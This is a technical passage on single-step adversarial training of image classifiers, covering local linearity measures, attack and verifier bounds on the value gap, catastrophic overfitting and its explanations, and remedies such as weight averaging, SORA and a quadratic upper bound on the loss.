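FOSC bounds the value gap only if the loss is concave. On the earlier loss with peaks of height 1 and 2, the slope at the lower peak is zero, so FOSC is zero there although the value gap is 1. The same can happen at the edge of the budget. The loss δ² + 0.1δ with |δ| ≤ 1 reaches 0.9 at δ = −1 and 1.1 at δ = 1. FOSC is zero at both ends because the gradient points out of the interval. FOSC is also zero at a minimum inside the budget.

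FOSC can also be low because the classifier is very confident. Where it gives the correct class a probability close to 1, cross-entropy is almost flat, so FOSC is close to zero for almost any perturbation. Cosines do not depend on the length of the gradient, so it helps to record them alongside FOSC.

### The largest Taylor remainder

Gradients at one or two points say little about the rest of the budget. Qin and colleagues define a local linearity measure that covers all of it:

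γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ|,

where g is the gradient at the clean picture. This is the largest order-one Taylor remainder in the box. It can replace the bound E in the earlier argument about value gaps, without any smoothness constant. The value gap of a linear step from the clean picture is then at most 2γ, and the robust loss is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ.

But computing γ also requires solving a non-concave maximisation. Qin and colleagues search for it with 50 steps of PGD, using the optimiser Adam to set the size of each step. The search has to start away from the clean picture because the remainder and its gradient are zero there. It may stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on γ, and neither of the two inequalities is certain to hold with the measured value.

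Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 while training wide residual networks with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was on the order of 10, and the trained networks had 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was on the order of 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%, rising only from 45.91% with four steps to 46.14% with sixteen.

A lower bound on γ gives a lower bound on L_xx, because the remainder is at most L_xx r²/2 and so L_xx must be at least 2γ/r². For a smooth network with γ = 0.1 on some picture, this lower bound is about 0.066. For the same budget, the small-domain theorem allows an L_xx of at most 0.00057 when τ = 0.1, L_θθ = 1 and the expansion starts at the clean picture. The networks trained with four or more steps are much closer to linear than the others, but still about a hundred times too curved for the theorem's guarantee.

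A large γ does not prove that the attack is weak. For the earlier linear classifier with a margin of 5, γ is 0.65 although FGSM is exact. Both cosines are 1 in this case, because the gradient changes only in length.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, avoid the search by computing the remainder only at the FGSM perturbation. This takes almost no extra computation, because FGSM training from the clean picture already computes both losses and the gradient. Averaged over the training set, the remainder jumped when an FGSM-trained network collapsed, but stayed negligible under TRADES, a multi-step method that penalises changes in the predicted probabilities. Like PertAlign, it gives no information about the loss away from the step. For example, with the loss δ₁ + 10δ₂², the remainder at (0.2, 0) is zero, while γ on the disc is 0.4.

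### Bracketing the value gap

Running a stronger attack on the same pictures and weights gives a lower bound on the value gap. If the training attack reaches a loss of 1.2 and the stronger attack reaches 1.5, the gap is at least 0.3. It may be larger, because the stronger attack can also miss the maximum.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss before their network collapsed. Even that gap may be too large for the bound to guarantee a small gradient. If the FGSM loss were 1.5, a ratio of 1.05 would mean an average gap of 0.075. With η = 0.075 and L_θθ = 1, the floor 4L_θθη on the squared envelope gradient would be 0.3, so the bound could not guarantee a gradient norm below 0.55.

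For their final evaluations they used PGD-50-10, which takes 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points and so needs about 500 input gradients per picture. Changing what the attack maximises can matter as much as adding steps. Wang and colleagues' standard PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 44.39% under PGD-10, 40.02% under PGD-20 and 36.33% under an attack on the differences between class scores. Qin and colleagues lowered the measured accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 54.43% to 48.79% by adding steps and restarts and attacking each wrong class separately.

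Several attacks can give similar estimates of a network's accuracy under attack that are all too high. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares attacks on a CIFAR-10 network from MMA training, which adapts the size of the perturbation to each image. Most of the attacks give accuracies between 47.05% and 48.69%, but the lowest is 39.76%. For a network pre-trained on other data, all the results lie between 54.92% and 57.07%. A set of attacks that is adequate for one network may therefore be inadequate for another.

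These figures are accuracies, but the value gap is a difference in loss. To bound the gap, one should compute the cross-entropy at every perturbation found, whichever objective the attack used, and keep the highest value for each image.

An upper bound requires a verifier. Exact verification is too slow for large networks, but faster, incomplete verifiers give a conservative bound. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes how to turn their output into a bound on the loss. For each wrong class j, the verifier computes an upper bound Mⱼ on that class's lead over the correct class anywhere in the budget. Cross-entropy rises with every lead, so

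φ(θ) ≤ log(1 + Σⱼ exp(Mⱼ)).

The bound holds even if no single perturbation attains all the leads at once.

The simplest verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with an interval for each colour value and computes an interval for each number inside the network, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the upper end combines the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. A ReLU replaces any negative end with zero. IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes, but it does not account for different units depending on the same input.

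The earlier one-input network illustrates how the two bounds combine. Suppose its score, ReLU(δ) − 2·ReLU(δ − 0.5), is the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit in a two-class problem, with |δ| ≤ 1. A single-step attack that starts at δ = 0.1 and overshoots to δ = 1 reaches a score of 0 and a loss of 0.693. An attack with smaller steps reaches the peak at δ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.974. The value gap of the single-step attack is therefore at least 0.974 − 0.693 = 0.281.

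| Verifier | Upper bound on the score | Upper bound on the loss | Value gap is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1 | 1.313 | 0.281 and 0.620 |
| Straight-line bounds on each ReLU | 0.75 | 1.137 | 0.281 and 0.444 |
| The same, after splitting one ReLU | 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.281 and 0.281 |

IBP gives 1 because it combines the highest value of the first ReLU, at δ = 1, with the lowest value of the second, which occurs only for δ ≤ 0.5. Branch and bound removes this slack by splitting the problem into subproblems, but takes much longer. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* allows it 15 seconds for each difference between class scores in one CIFAR-10 experiment. With nine wrong classes, verification could take up to 135 seconds per picture, or nearly 16 days for all 10,000 test pictures on one machine.

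The bracket may remain too wide to be useful on ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes such networks as robust to the attacks used in training but not amenable to formal guarantees. Certified training tightens the upper bound by including it in the training loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that IBP-based methods currently give the best results, although IBP's bounds are relatively loose.

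This tightness comes with lower accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one of the IBP-based methods in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* has a verified accuracy of 35.44% and a clean accuracy of 53.35%. The adversarially trained network of Qin and colleagues that scored 48.79% under their strongest attack had a clean accuracy of 85.11%. A tight bracket on a certified network gives no information about the value gap on a different network trained with PGD.

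Knowing the value gap exactly does not determine the gradient error. A partial check is to compute the weight gradient at the strongest perturbation found and compare it with the gradient used in training. A small difference is reassuring only if the stronger attack has found a true maximiser. A large difference may only mean that two local maxima have nearly equal loss, in which case a small value gap still limits the harm as measured by the Moreau envelope.

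### Which checks to run, and when

The costs below are per picture and come on top of FGSM training.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PertAlign | How far the input gradient turns during the step | Curvature at right angles to the step; distant peaks | Almost none |
| FOSC | Whether a linear approximation at δ̂ predicts further gain | Higher peaks elsewhere | Almost none |
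| Remainder at the FGSM point | Error of the predicted loss at that point | Errors elsewhere in the budget | Almost none |
| Gradient alignment | How much the gradient turns at random points | Sharp curvature in a few directions | One input gradient |
| γ(ε, x) | Largest linear error found in the budget | Larger errors that the search does not find; whether the error affects the choice of perturbation | About 50 input gradients |
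| PGD-50-10 | A lower bound on the value gap | Peaks that PGD does not reach | About 500 input gradients |
| Verified bound | An upper bound on the value gap | How much of the bound is slack | Two forward passes for IBP; up to minutes for branch and bound |

A sensible order is to use the cheap measures to decide when to run the expensive ones:

1. Record PertAlign, FOSC and the FGSM remainder for every batch, and look for sudden changes from their recent values.
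2. Run PGD-50-10 on a fixed set of held-out pictures at regular intervals, and immediately after any sudden change. With 100 pictures, each run needs about 50,000 input gradients, as many as one pass of FGSM through the CIFAR-10 training set.
3. Compare the average loss gap with the value gap that the convergence bound allows, τ²/(4L_θθ). If the gap is already larger, the bound cannot guarantee the target τ, and there is no need for a verifier.
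4. If the gap is small enough, try attacks with other objectives, including AutoAttack. Measure γ as well if the guarantee relies on a linear approximation.
5. Compute IBP bounds if the application needs a proof, and use branch and bound on the pictures where the bracket is still too wide.

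## How single-step training can destroy its own approximation

The convergence bounds treat L_xx as a constant, but the curvature of the loss in the input depends on the weights, so training can change it. FGSM training lowers the loss at only one point per image, the end of the linear step. It can do this by making the network more robust or by curving the loss surface so that the highest losses lie away from that point. This curving is the most common explanation for catastrophic overfitting, in which a network loses its robustness to PGD within about an epoch but still resists FGSM.

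### Lowering the loss at the wrong point

One weight and one input value are enough to reproduce the failure. Let the loss be

ℓ(θ, δ) = 1 + δ + θ(2δ − 3δ²), with δ between 0 and 1.

The clean loss is always 1. For θ ≥ 0, the slope of the loss at the clean input is positive, so FGSM gives δ = 1, where the loss is 2 − θ. The gradient with respect to θ there is −1, so training keeps raising θ.

| θ | Size of the curvature in δ | Loss at the FGSM point | Robust loss | Worst-case δ | Gradient of the robust loss |
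|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 2.04 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Up to θ = 0.25, FGSM finds the true maximum and training works as intended. Beyond that, the maximum moves inside the budget and a value gap appears, but each update still lowers the robust loss until θ reaches 0.5. After that, every update raises the robust loss while the training loss keeps falling. At θ = 2, the training loss is zero and the robust loss is higher than at the start. PGD with small steps would find the interior peak, and training on it would settle near θ = 0.5.

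Trained networks show the same signs. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that, after a collapse, the loss was highest in the middle of the budget rather than at its edge. Lin, Yu and Liu, in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, describe training images whose loss falls after the attack step, as it does in the example once θ exceeds 1. Teymourian and colleagues varied the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy was high with a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply with the smaller step of 2/255.

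### From discovery to the curvature explanation

Wong, Rice and Kolter named the phenomenon in *Fast is better than free* (2020), which revived FGSM training as a faster substitute for PGD training. They suspected that it occurred because FGSM from the clean image normally lands on a corner of the ℓ∞ box, so the network might become robust only at the corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD-10 perturbation to a corner before training on it. Accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0.00% for FGSM training. Training on corners is therefore harmless if the attack chooses effective ones.

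In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM run on CIFAR-10, training collapsed around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also produced a collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four small filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse, so a few weights controlled most of the curvature in this small network. They could not find comparable filters in deep networks.

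Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tracked curvature during training by averaging the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian over 100 training pictures. This average rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training, then levelled off under PGD but shot up under FGSM. In their main experiment, it ended up 100 times as high under FGSM as under PGD.

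That experiment also tested why the curvature grows. The researchers added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 photograph, using a different pattern for each class. With patterns of strength 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, FGSM training collapsed around epoch 8, although it does not collapse on the original photographs at that budget. When they removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, the curvature stayed low and training did not collapse at any combination of strength and budget they had tried before. They conclude that the network becomes more non-linear to combine easy features with harder, more robust ones, and that this non-linearity breaks FGSM. Once FGSM fails, training no longer rewards the harder features, and the network goes back to relying on the easy ones.

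*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a similar loss on unmodified data. After a collapse, the network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

### Following the weights through a collapse

Most training logs record robustness once per epoch, which is too infrequent to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the current weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches. The average moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights at each update, so it mainly reflects the last few thousand updates. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

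| | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later | Averaged weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between training-attack and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Once the cosine has fallen to 0.00, the network trains on perturbations that do little harm, so the procedure is close to ordinary training. The rise in clean accuracy fits this, since ordinary training usually gives higher clean accuracy than adversarial training.

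The network's batch-normalisation layers store statistics for the current weights, and the averaged network performs no better than chance if it uses them. Before testing, Pan recomputed these statistics for the averaged weights on 4,096 training images.

Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that robustness fell over about 75 batches. The cosine gave some warning, declining from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. Monitoring training with a weak attack would have misleadingly shown an improvement, because accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 attacks were succeeding.

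The collapse also reached some pictures earlier than others. Of the held-out pictures that the network initially classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median picture. In these pictures, the correct class tended to have only a small lead initially. In a second, independently trained network, the pictures became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

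### Why the training loss barely registers the change

To see what the optimiser could detect, Pan interpolated between the averaged weights w̄ and the current weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α between 0 and 1.

At each α, training loss was measured with a fresh FGSM attack and robustness with PGD-10. There were twelve paths, one for each pair of checkpoints, with six pairs from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path and was no lower at the collapsed end than at the averaged end. On the six paths from after the collapse, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, mostly beyond α = 0.6 to 0.8.

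If the training loss is flat in some direction, its gradient has almost no component in that direction to pull the weights back. Pan argues that the weights therefore drift along such directions because of noise from random batches. The robust loss varies considerably along these paths, but the training gradient doesn't reflect this because FGSM no longer finds the perturbations that have become harmful.

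A 7.5% change in the loss may be larger than it sounds. Pan's training uses label smoothing of 0.4, which under the usual definition sets the target probability at 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each other class. The lowest possible loss is then 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing and is about 1.9, a band of 7.5% on either side covers a third of the range between these two values. Repeating the test without smoothing would show how flat the path is.

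The argument about averaging also has a gap. Pan assumes that the drift is stationary, and so cancels out in the average, but also that the current weights move ever farther away, as in a random walk. A random walk is not stationary, and the mean squared distance of its running average also grows, at a third of the rate. The average should therefore lag behind the weights rather than stay in place. Pan's survey of published training runs also suggests this lag. In all nine CIFAR-100 collapses that Pan could reconstruct, the averaged weights collapsed too, 1 to 29 epochs later. On CIFAR-10, they collapsed in four of eleven cases, 6 to 24 epochs later, and did not collapse before training ended in the other seven.

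### Resetting to the averaged weights

A lagging average of the weights can still be useful if it is robust when the collapse is detected. Pan's remedy is to measure PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch and replace the current weights with the averaged ones if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run can have at most five resets. The 8-point threshold lies between the largest dip in 600 epochs of healthy training (6.5 points) and the smallest first dip in an observed collapse (9.6 points).

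*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) had already proposed switching to PGD-10 training for a few batches when validation robustness falls. This restores robustness but requires some extra computation. Pan's reset needs no additional gradients, since the protocol measures validation robustness anyway.

Pan combined the reset with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without the reset collapsed, ending with AutoAttack accuracies of about 7.5%. With the reset, none of the four runs collapsed, and their average accuracy was 50.45%. This is slightly above the best earlier single-step result in the comparison (50.10%) and about the same as PGD training with averaged weights (50.49%), which takes about twice as long.

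The per-run results make the reset's contribution look smaller. It was triggered in only one of the four runs. Two runs without the reset collapsed, but one of those collapses would not have triggered it, because PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out pictures stayed at 59% while the network failed on test pictures. The matching run with the reset did not collapse, possibly because small changes to the code alter the random numbers. The reset was never triggered in the reported runs on CIFAR-100 and the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, so their high scores come from the underlying method.

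The reset can rescue a run if it comes while the average is still robust. The best evidence comes from variations on the run in which the reset did act. With a threshold of 8 points, the run finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run finished at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without a detector, gave 49.99%.

Plain FGSM training gained little from the reset, reaching 38.34%. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in its drift, which shifts the average in the same direction. Pan also notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%.

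### Attack, curvature or drift

Several explanations attribute catastrophic overfitting to the attack. Teymourian and colleagues point to its fixed step size. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) proposes that the perturbation carries information from the network itself, which the network learns to use to recognise perturbed pictures. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that determines the prediction whatever the picture shows. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) observed the same collapse with a single step of another attack, DeepFool, so the sign step of FGSM is not essential to it.

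Experiments by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, which switched the collapse on and off by changing the data, support the curvature explanation. However, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) finds in a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. Increased curvature may therefore be a common cause of the collapse without always producing it.

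Pan presents weight drift as an alternative to both, but the three explanations partly describe the same event. A direction in weight space can be flat for the FGSM loss and steep for the PGD loss only if FGSM misses high losses inside the budget, and it misses them because the loss has become nonlinear there. The explanations differ on what moves the weights. In the toy example, the gradient of the training loss pushes θ into the collapse, while in Pan's account the weights drift there by chance.

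Three experiments could help to separate these explanations:

- **Average the training gradient.** Just before a collapse, compute the gradient over the whole training set and project it onto the direction in which the weights are about to move. A consistent downhill slope would indicate a push, and a value near zero would indicate drift.
- **Restart from one healthy checkpoint.** If batch noise causes the collapse, different batch orders should lead to different directions and onset times, and larger batches should delay it.
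- **Transplant the perturbations.** Add the FGSM perturbation of one picture to a picture of another class. If it works as a trigger, the prediction should follow the perturbation's source. Curvature alone does not predict this.

For plain FGSM training, the existing evidence somewhat supports the idea that training itself pushes the model towards collapse. Pan's three runs collapsed within two epochs of one another, although a shared learning-rate schedule could also explain that. Pan also attributes the failed resets to a persistent bias.

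The location of the damage is also unsettled. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) finds that the earlier layers distort first and most. In Pan's network, eight groups of weights in the last two stages accounted for 58% of the squared weight change. Both findings can be true, because a small change in an early layer can have large effects in later layers. Restoring the most-changed weights raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

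### How the onset depends on the budget

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, five times each. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. Starting the step from a random point extended this to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the methods performed almost equally well only up to 4/255. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under PGD-50-10 at the end of training.

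| Training attack | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD with two steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The 9.92% for two-step PGD has a standard deviation of 14 points because only some runs collapsed. A second step therefore raises the budget at which training collapses but does not prevent collapse altogether.

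The collapse also happens earlier with a larger budget. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-18 collapsed at epoch 23 with a budget of 8/255 and at epoch 10 with 16/255. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "delayed" for methods that avoid the collapse at one budget but not at a larger one, or in a short training run but not in a longer one. A method that avoids collapse for 30 epochs at 8/255 may therefore still collapse over 200 epochs.

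The Taylor bounds may explain why the budget matters. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* studies an iteration for ℓ2 budgets that repeatedly replaces δ with ε times the normalised gradient at x + δ. The iteration converges if 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖ is below 1, where ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. This ratio is twice the earlier bound on the relative error of a linear step, with ‖H‖ in place of L_xx. If curvature grows a hundredfold and the gradient norm stays the same, the budget must shrink a hundredfold, for example from 8/255 to 0.08/255, to keep the ratio unchanged.

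The same paper finds that ℓ∞ training at 8/255 collapses while ℓ2 training at 32/255 remains stable, and attributes the difference to gradients concentrated in a few colour values. But the ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, and the ℓ2 budget only 0.125, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did make ℓ2 training collapse by adding patterns to the images.

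The budget at which training collapses depends on the data. The added patterns caused collapses on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original photographs is stable. Removing fine detail from the photographs raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training at 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, but did not help at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training on ImageNet did not collapse even at 6/255, although for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels that budget allows a Euclidean distance of about 9.1, five times the distance at which CIFAR-10 training fails. FGSM training with a random start did collapse on ImageNet at that budget, after about three epochs, which reverses the order seen on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat these runs with other random seeds because ImageNet training takes so much computation.

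## Keeping the approximation accurate during training

FGSM training fails when the loss curves so much inside the budget that a single linear step no longer reaches high losses. To prevent this, one can penalise the curvature, change the step, change the loss used to update the weights, or take more inner steps. Many published methods combine two of these.

### Penalising the Taylor error

Let g be the input gradient at the clean picture x. The change in loss under any allowed perturbation splits into a linear part and a remainder:

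ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = g·δ + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ].

The absolute value of the bracket is at most γ(ε, x), the largest order-one remainder in the budget, so

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x).

A perturbation can therefore raise the loss only through the slope or the remainder. Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and colleagues introduced, penalises both. Its training objective is

ℓ(x) + c₁ γ(ε, x) + c₂ |g·δ_γ|,

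where δ_γ is the perturbation with the largest remainder and c₁ and c₂ are adjustable weights. This objective is not itself an upper bound on the robust loss, because some other perturbation may have a larger slope term than δ_γ, and because a short search usually underestimates γ.

For cross-entropy, a small γ also limits the slope. If p_y is the probability of the correct class, Qin and colleagues prove that

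|g·δ| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p_y),

where e is the error of a quadratic approximation that treats the class scores as linear in the input. Cross-entropy bends when the scores move relative to one another, so a loss that stays almost straight across the budget leaves them little room to move. With p_y = 0.8 and e = 0, a γ of 0.1 limits the slope term to 0.5, and a γ of 0.01 limits it to 0.16. In practice, keeping the slope term in the objective still helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

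Each step of the search for δ_γ needs one input gradient, so a two-step search needs three gradients in total, including g. The weight update also needs mixed second derivatives, because g depends on the weights. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with a two-step search took 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training with 30 PGD steps. Its accuracy under a multi-step attack on 1,000 test images was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. At 16/255, even with a ten-step search, the method's accuracy under attack was 6.1%, about the same as adversarial training (6.3%), and its clean accuracy was lower (51.2% compared with 64.1%).

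Gradient-alignment training (GradAlign), which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, penalises changes in the direction of the gradient. It adds

0.2 · [1 − cos(∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + ξ))]

to the loss at the FGSM perturbation, where ξ is a random point in the budget. This takes only two input gradients, but differentiating their cosine with respect to the weights again requires second derivatives. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, timed the method on CIFAR-10. On a ResNet-18 it took 3.02 hours, longer than the 2.34 hours for PGD-10 training, and on a wide ResNet it took 20.8 hours against 24.2. It therefore offers little or no saving over the multi-step training it was meant to replace.

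ELLE, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids second derivatives by using only loss values. It draws two random points x_a and x_b in the budget and a random t between 0 and 1, and sets x_c = (1 − t)x_a + t x_b. The penalty is

[ℓ(x_c) − (1 − t)ℓ(x_a) − tℓ(x_b)]².

If the loss is quadratic with Hessian H, the expression in brackets equals −½t(1 − t)dᵀHd, where d = x_b − x_a. The penalty therefore measures curvature along d without computing a Hessian. However, d is a random direction, so the penalty has the same weakness in high dimensions as gradient alignment. In the earlier example of a loss that curves along a single direction, dᵀHd is on average about 4,600 times smaller than the same expression for the worst corner of the box. This may be one reason the penalty needs a weight of 1,000 or more.

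Teymourian and colleagues found that ELLE took twice as long as their own single-step method and used three times the memory. On wide ResNets, large values of the penalty often caused numerical overflow and made training fail. The best penalty weight depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-10 was highest at a weight of 1,000, the smallest they tried. On PathMNIST, a nine-class set of small colour images of colon tissue, it was highest at 16,000.

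### Random starts and larger noise

Some changes to the step add almost no computation. The random-start version of FGSM from *Fast is better than free* starts at a random point in the box, takes a step of 10/255 for a budget of 8/255, and clips the result to the budget. N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise*, draws noise from a box twice as wide, takes a step of ε, and does not clip to the budget. Both methods need one input gradient, like plain FGSM.

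Without clipping, an N-FGSM perturbation can change a colour value by up to 3ε, and typically changes it by about 1.5ε. The loss at such a perturbation can exceed φ(θ), the maximum within the budget, so the value gap can be negative. N-FGSM therefore does not approximately solve the inner problem for budget ε. Convergence bounds that assume a small value gap do not apply to it, and the case for using it is empirical.

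### Overfitting to one perturbation size

Teymourian and colleagues, whose collapsed network resisted a large FGSM step but not a smaller one, also tested other step sizes on CIFAR-10.

| Size of FGSM step | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after FGSM training | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Accuracy after SORA training | 69.4% | 64.0% | 51.8% | 40.4% | 32.9% |

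True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger box contains every perturbation in a smaller one. The jump from 38.2% to 91.3% therefore means that the larger step misses a harmful perturbation that the smaller step finds for at least 53% of the pictures. Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern epsilon overfitting, because the network has adapted to the step size used in training. Training with a larger budget moves the peak in accuracy to larger steps. Testing for the pattern requires one input gradient for each picture, plus one forward pass for each step size.

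### SORA: adapting the step to the curvature

The same paper's training method, SORA, adjusts the step to the measured curvature. Let s = sign(g). Along this direction, the quadratic approximation of the loss is

ℓ(x + αs) ≈ ℓ(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² sᵀHs.

If sᵀHs is negative, the maximum is at α\* = −‖g‖₁/(sᵀHs). The gradient g′ at the end of a trial step α reveals the curvature, since s·g′ ≈ ‖g‖₁ + α sᵀHs. Substituting gives

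α\* = α/(1 − R), where R = s·g′/‖g‖₁.

R is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. For the earlier loss δ − 5δ², the slope is 1 at the clean input and −2 after a step of 0.3. So R is −2, and the formula gives 0.3/3 = 0.1, which is the exact maximiser. If R is 1 or more, the loss does not bend downward and the method takes the largest step it allows.

SORA gets g′ from the backward pass of the weight update, the same pass that lets PertAlign be calculated with almost no extra computation. It averages R over recent batches and uses the result for the next batch, so it needs no more gradients than FGSM training. It also starts from a random point, replaces the α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, and caps α\* at 2ε. It draws a separate step for each colour value, uniformly between 0 and α\*.

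At 8/255, these settings keep α\* at its cap as long as the slope retains at least 68% of its initial value. On CIFAR-10 this was the case after a few early batches, so the CIFAR-10 results say almost nothing about the adaptive part. PathMNIST is a better test because the step kept changing there. Teymourian and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured accuracy under PGD-10:

| Version of SORA on PathMNIST | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
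|---|---|
| Complete | 45.56% |
| Without random steps for each colour value | 45.35% |
| With the step size clamped | 34.08% |
| Without the adaptive step | 17.23% |

On this dataset, adjusting the step mattered far more than randomising it, although the paper stresses the variety of perturbation sizes. Removing the adaptation lowered the score by 28 points, while removing the random steps lowered it by only 0.2.

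SORA's fixed settings are also less universal than they seem, because its developers chose them using PathMNIST. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy on that dataset from 45.56% to 19.90%. With the larger constant, the step shrinks only after the slope has fallen 80% from its initial value, which is probably too late.

### A quadratic upper bound on the outer loss

You and Lee replace the loss used to update the weights and keep the attack unchanged. Let z and z′ be the vectors of class scores (logits) for the clean and perturbed pictures. Let L be the cross-entropy as a function of the scores, p the vector of predicted class probabilities for the clean picture, and y the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of L at z is p − y.

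Its Hessian is diag(p) − ppᵀ, with p now taken at whichever scores one evaluates it. Since L is convex in the scores, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The absolute values in its column j add up to 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which is at most ½, so no eigenvalue exceeds ½ either. Taylor's theorem then gives

L(z) + (p − y)·(z′ − z) ≤ L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (p − y)·(z′ − z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

The right-hand side is the quadratic upper bound (QUB). It holds for ReLU networks and for perturbations of any size, because it expands the loss in the scores instead of the input. The remainder bounds for an expansion in the input need a finite L_xx.

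Suppose a two-class classifier scores an image's correct class 2.2 higher than the other class, and the perturbation closes this gap by moving each score by 1.1. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69, and the bound is 0.93. The bound can be much looser. Raising all ten scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier by 1 leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged but adds 2.5 to the bound.

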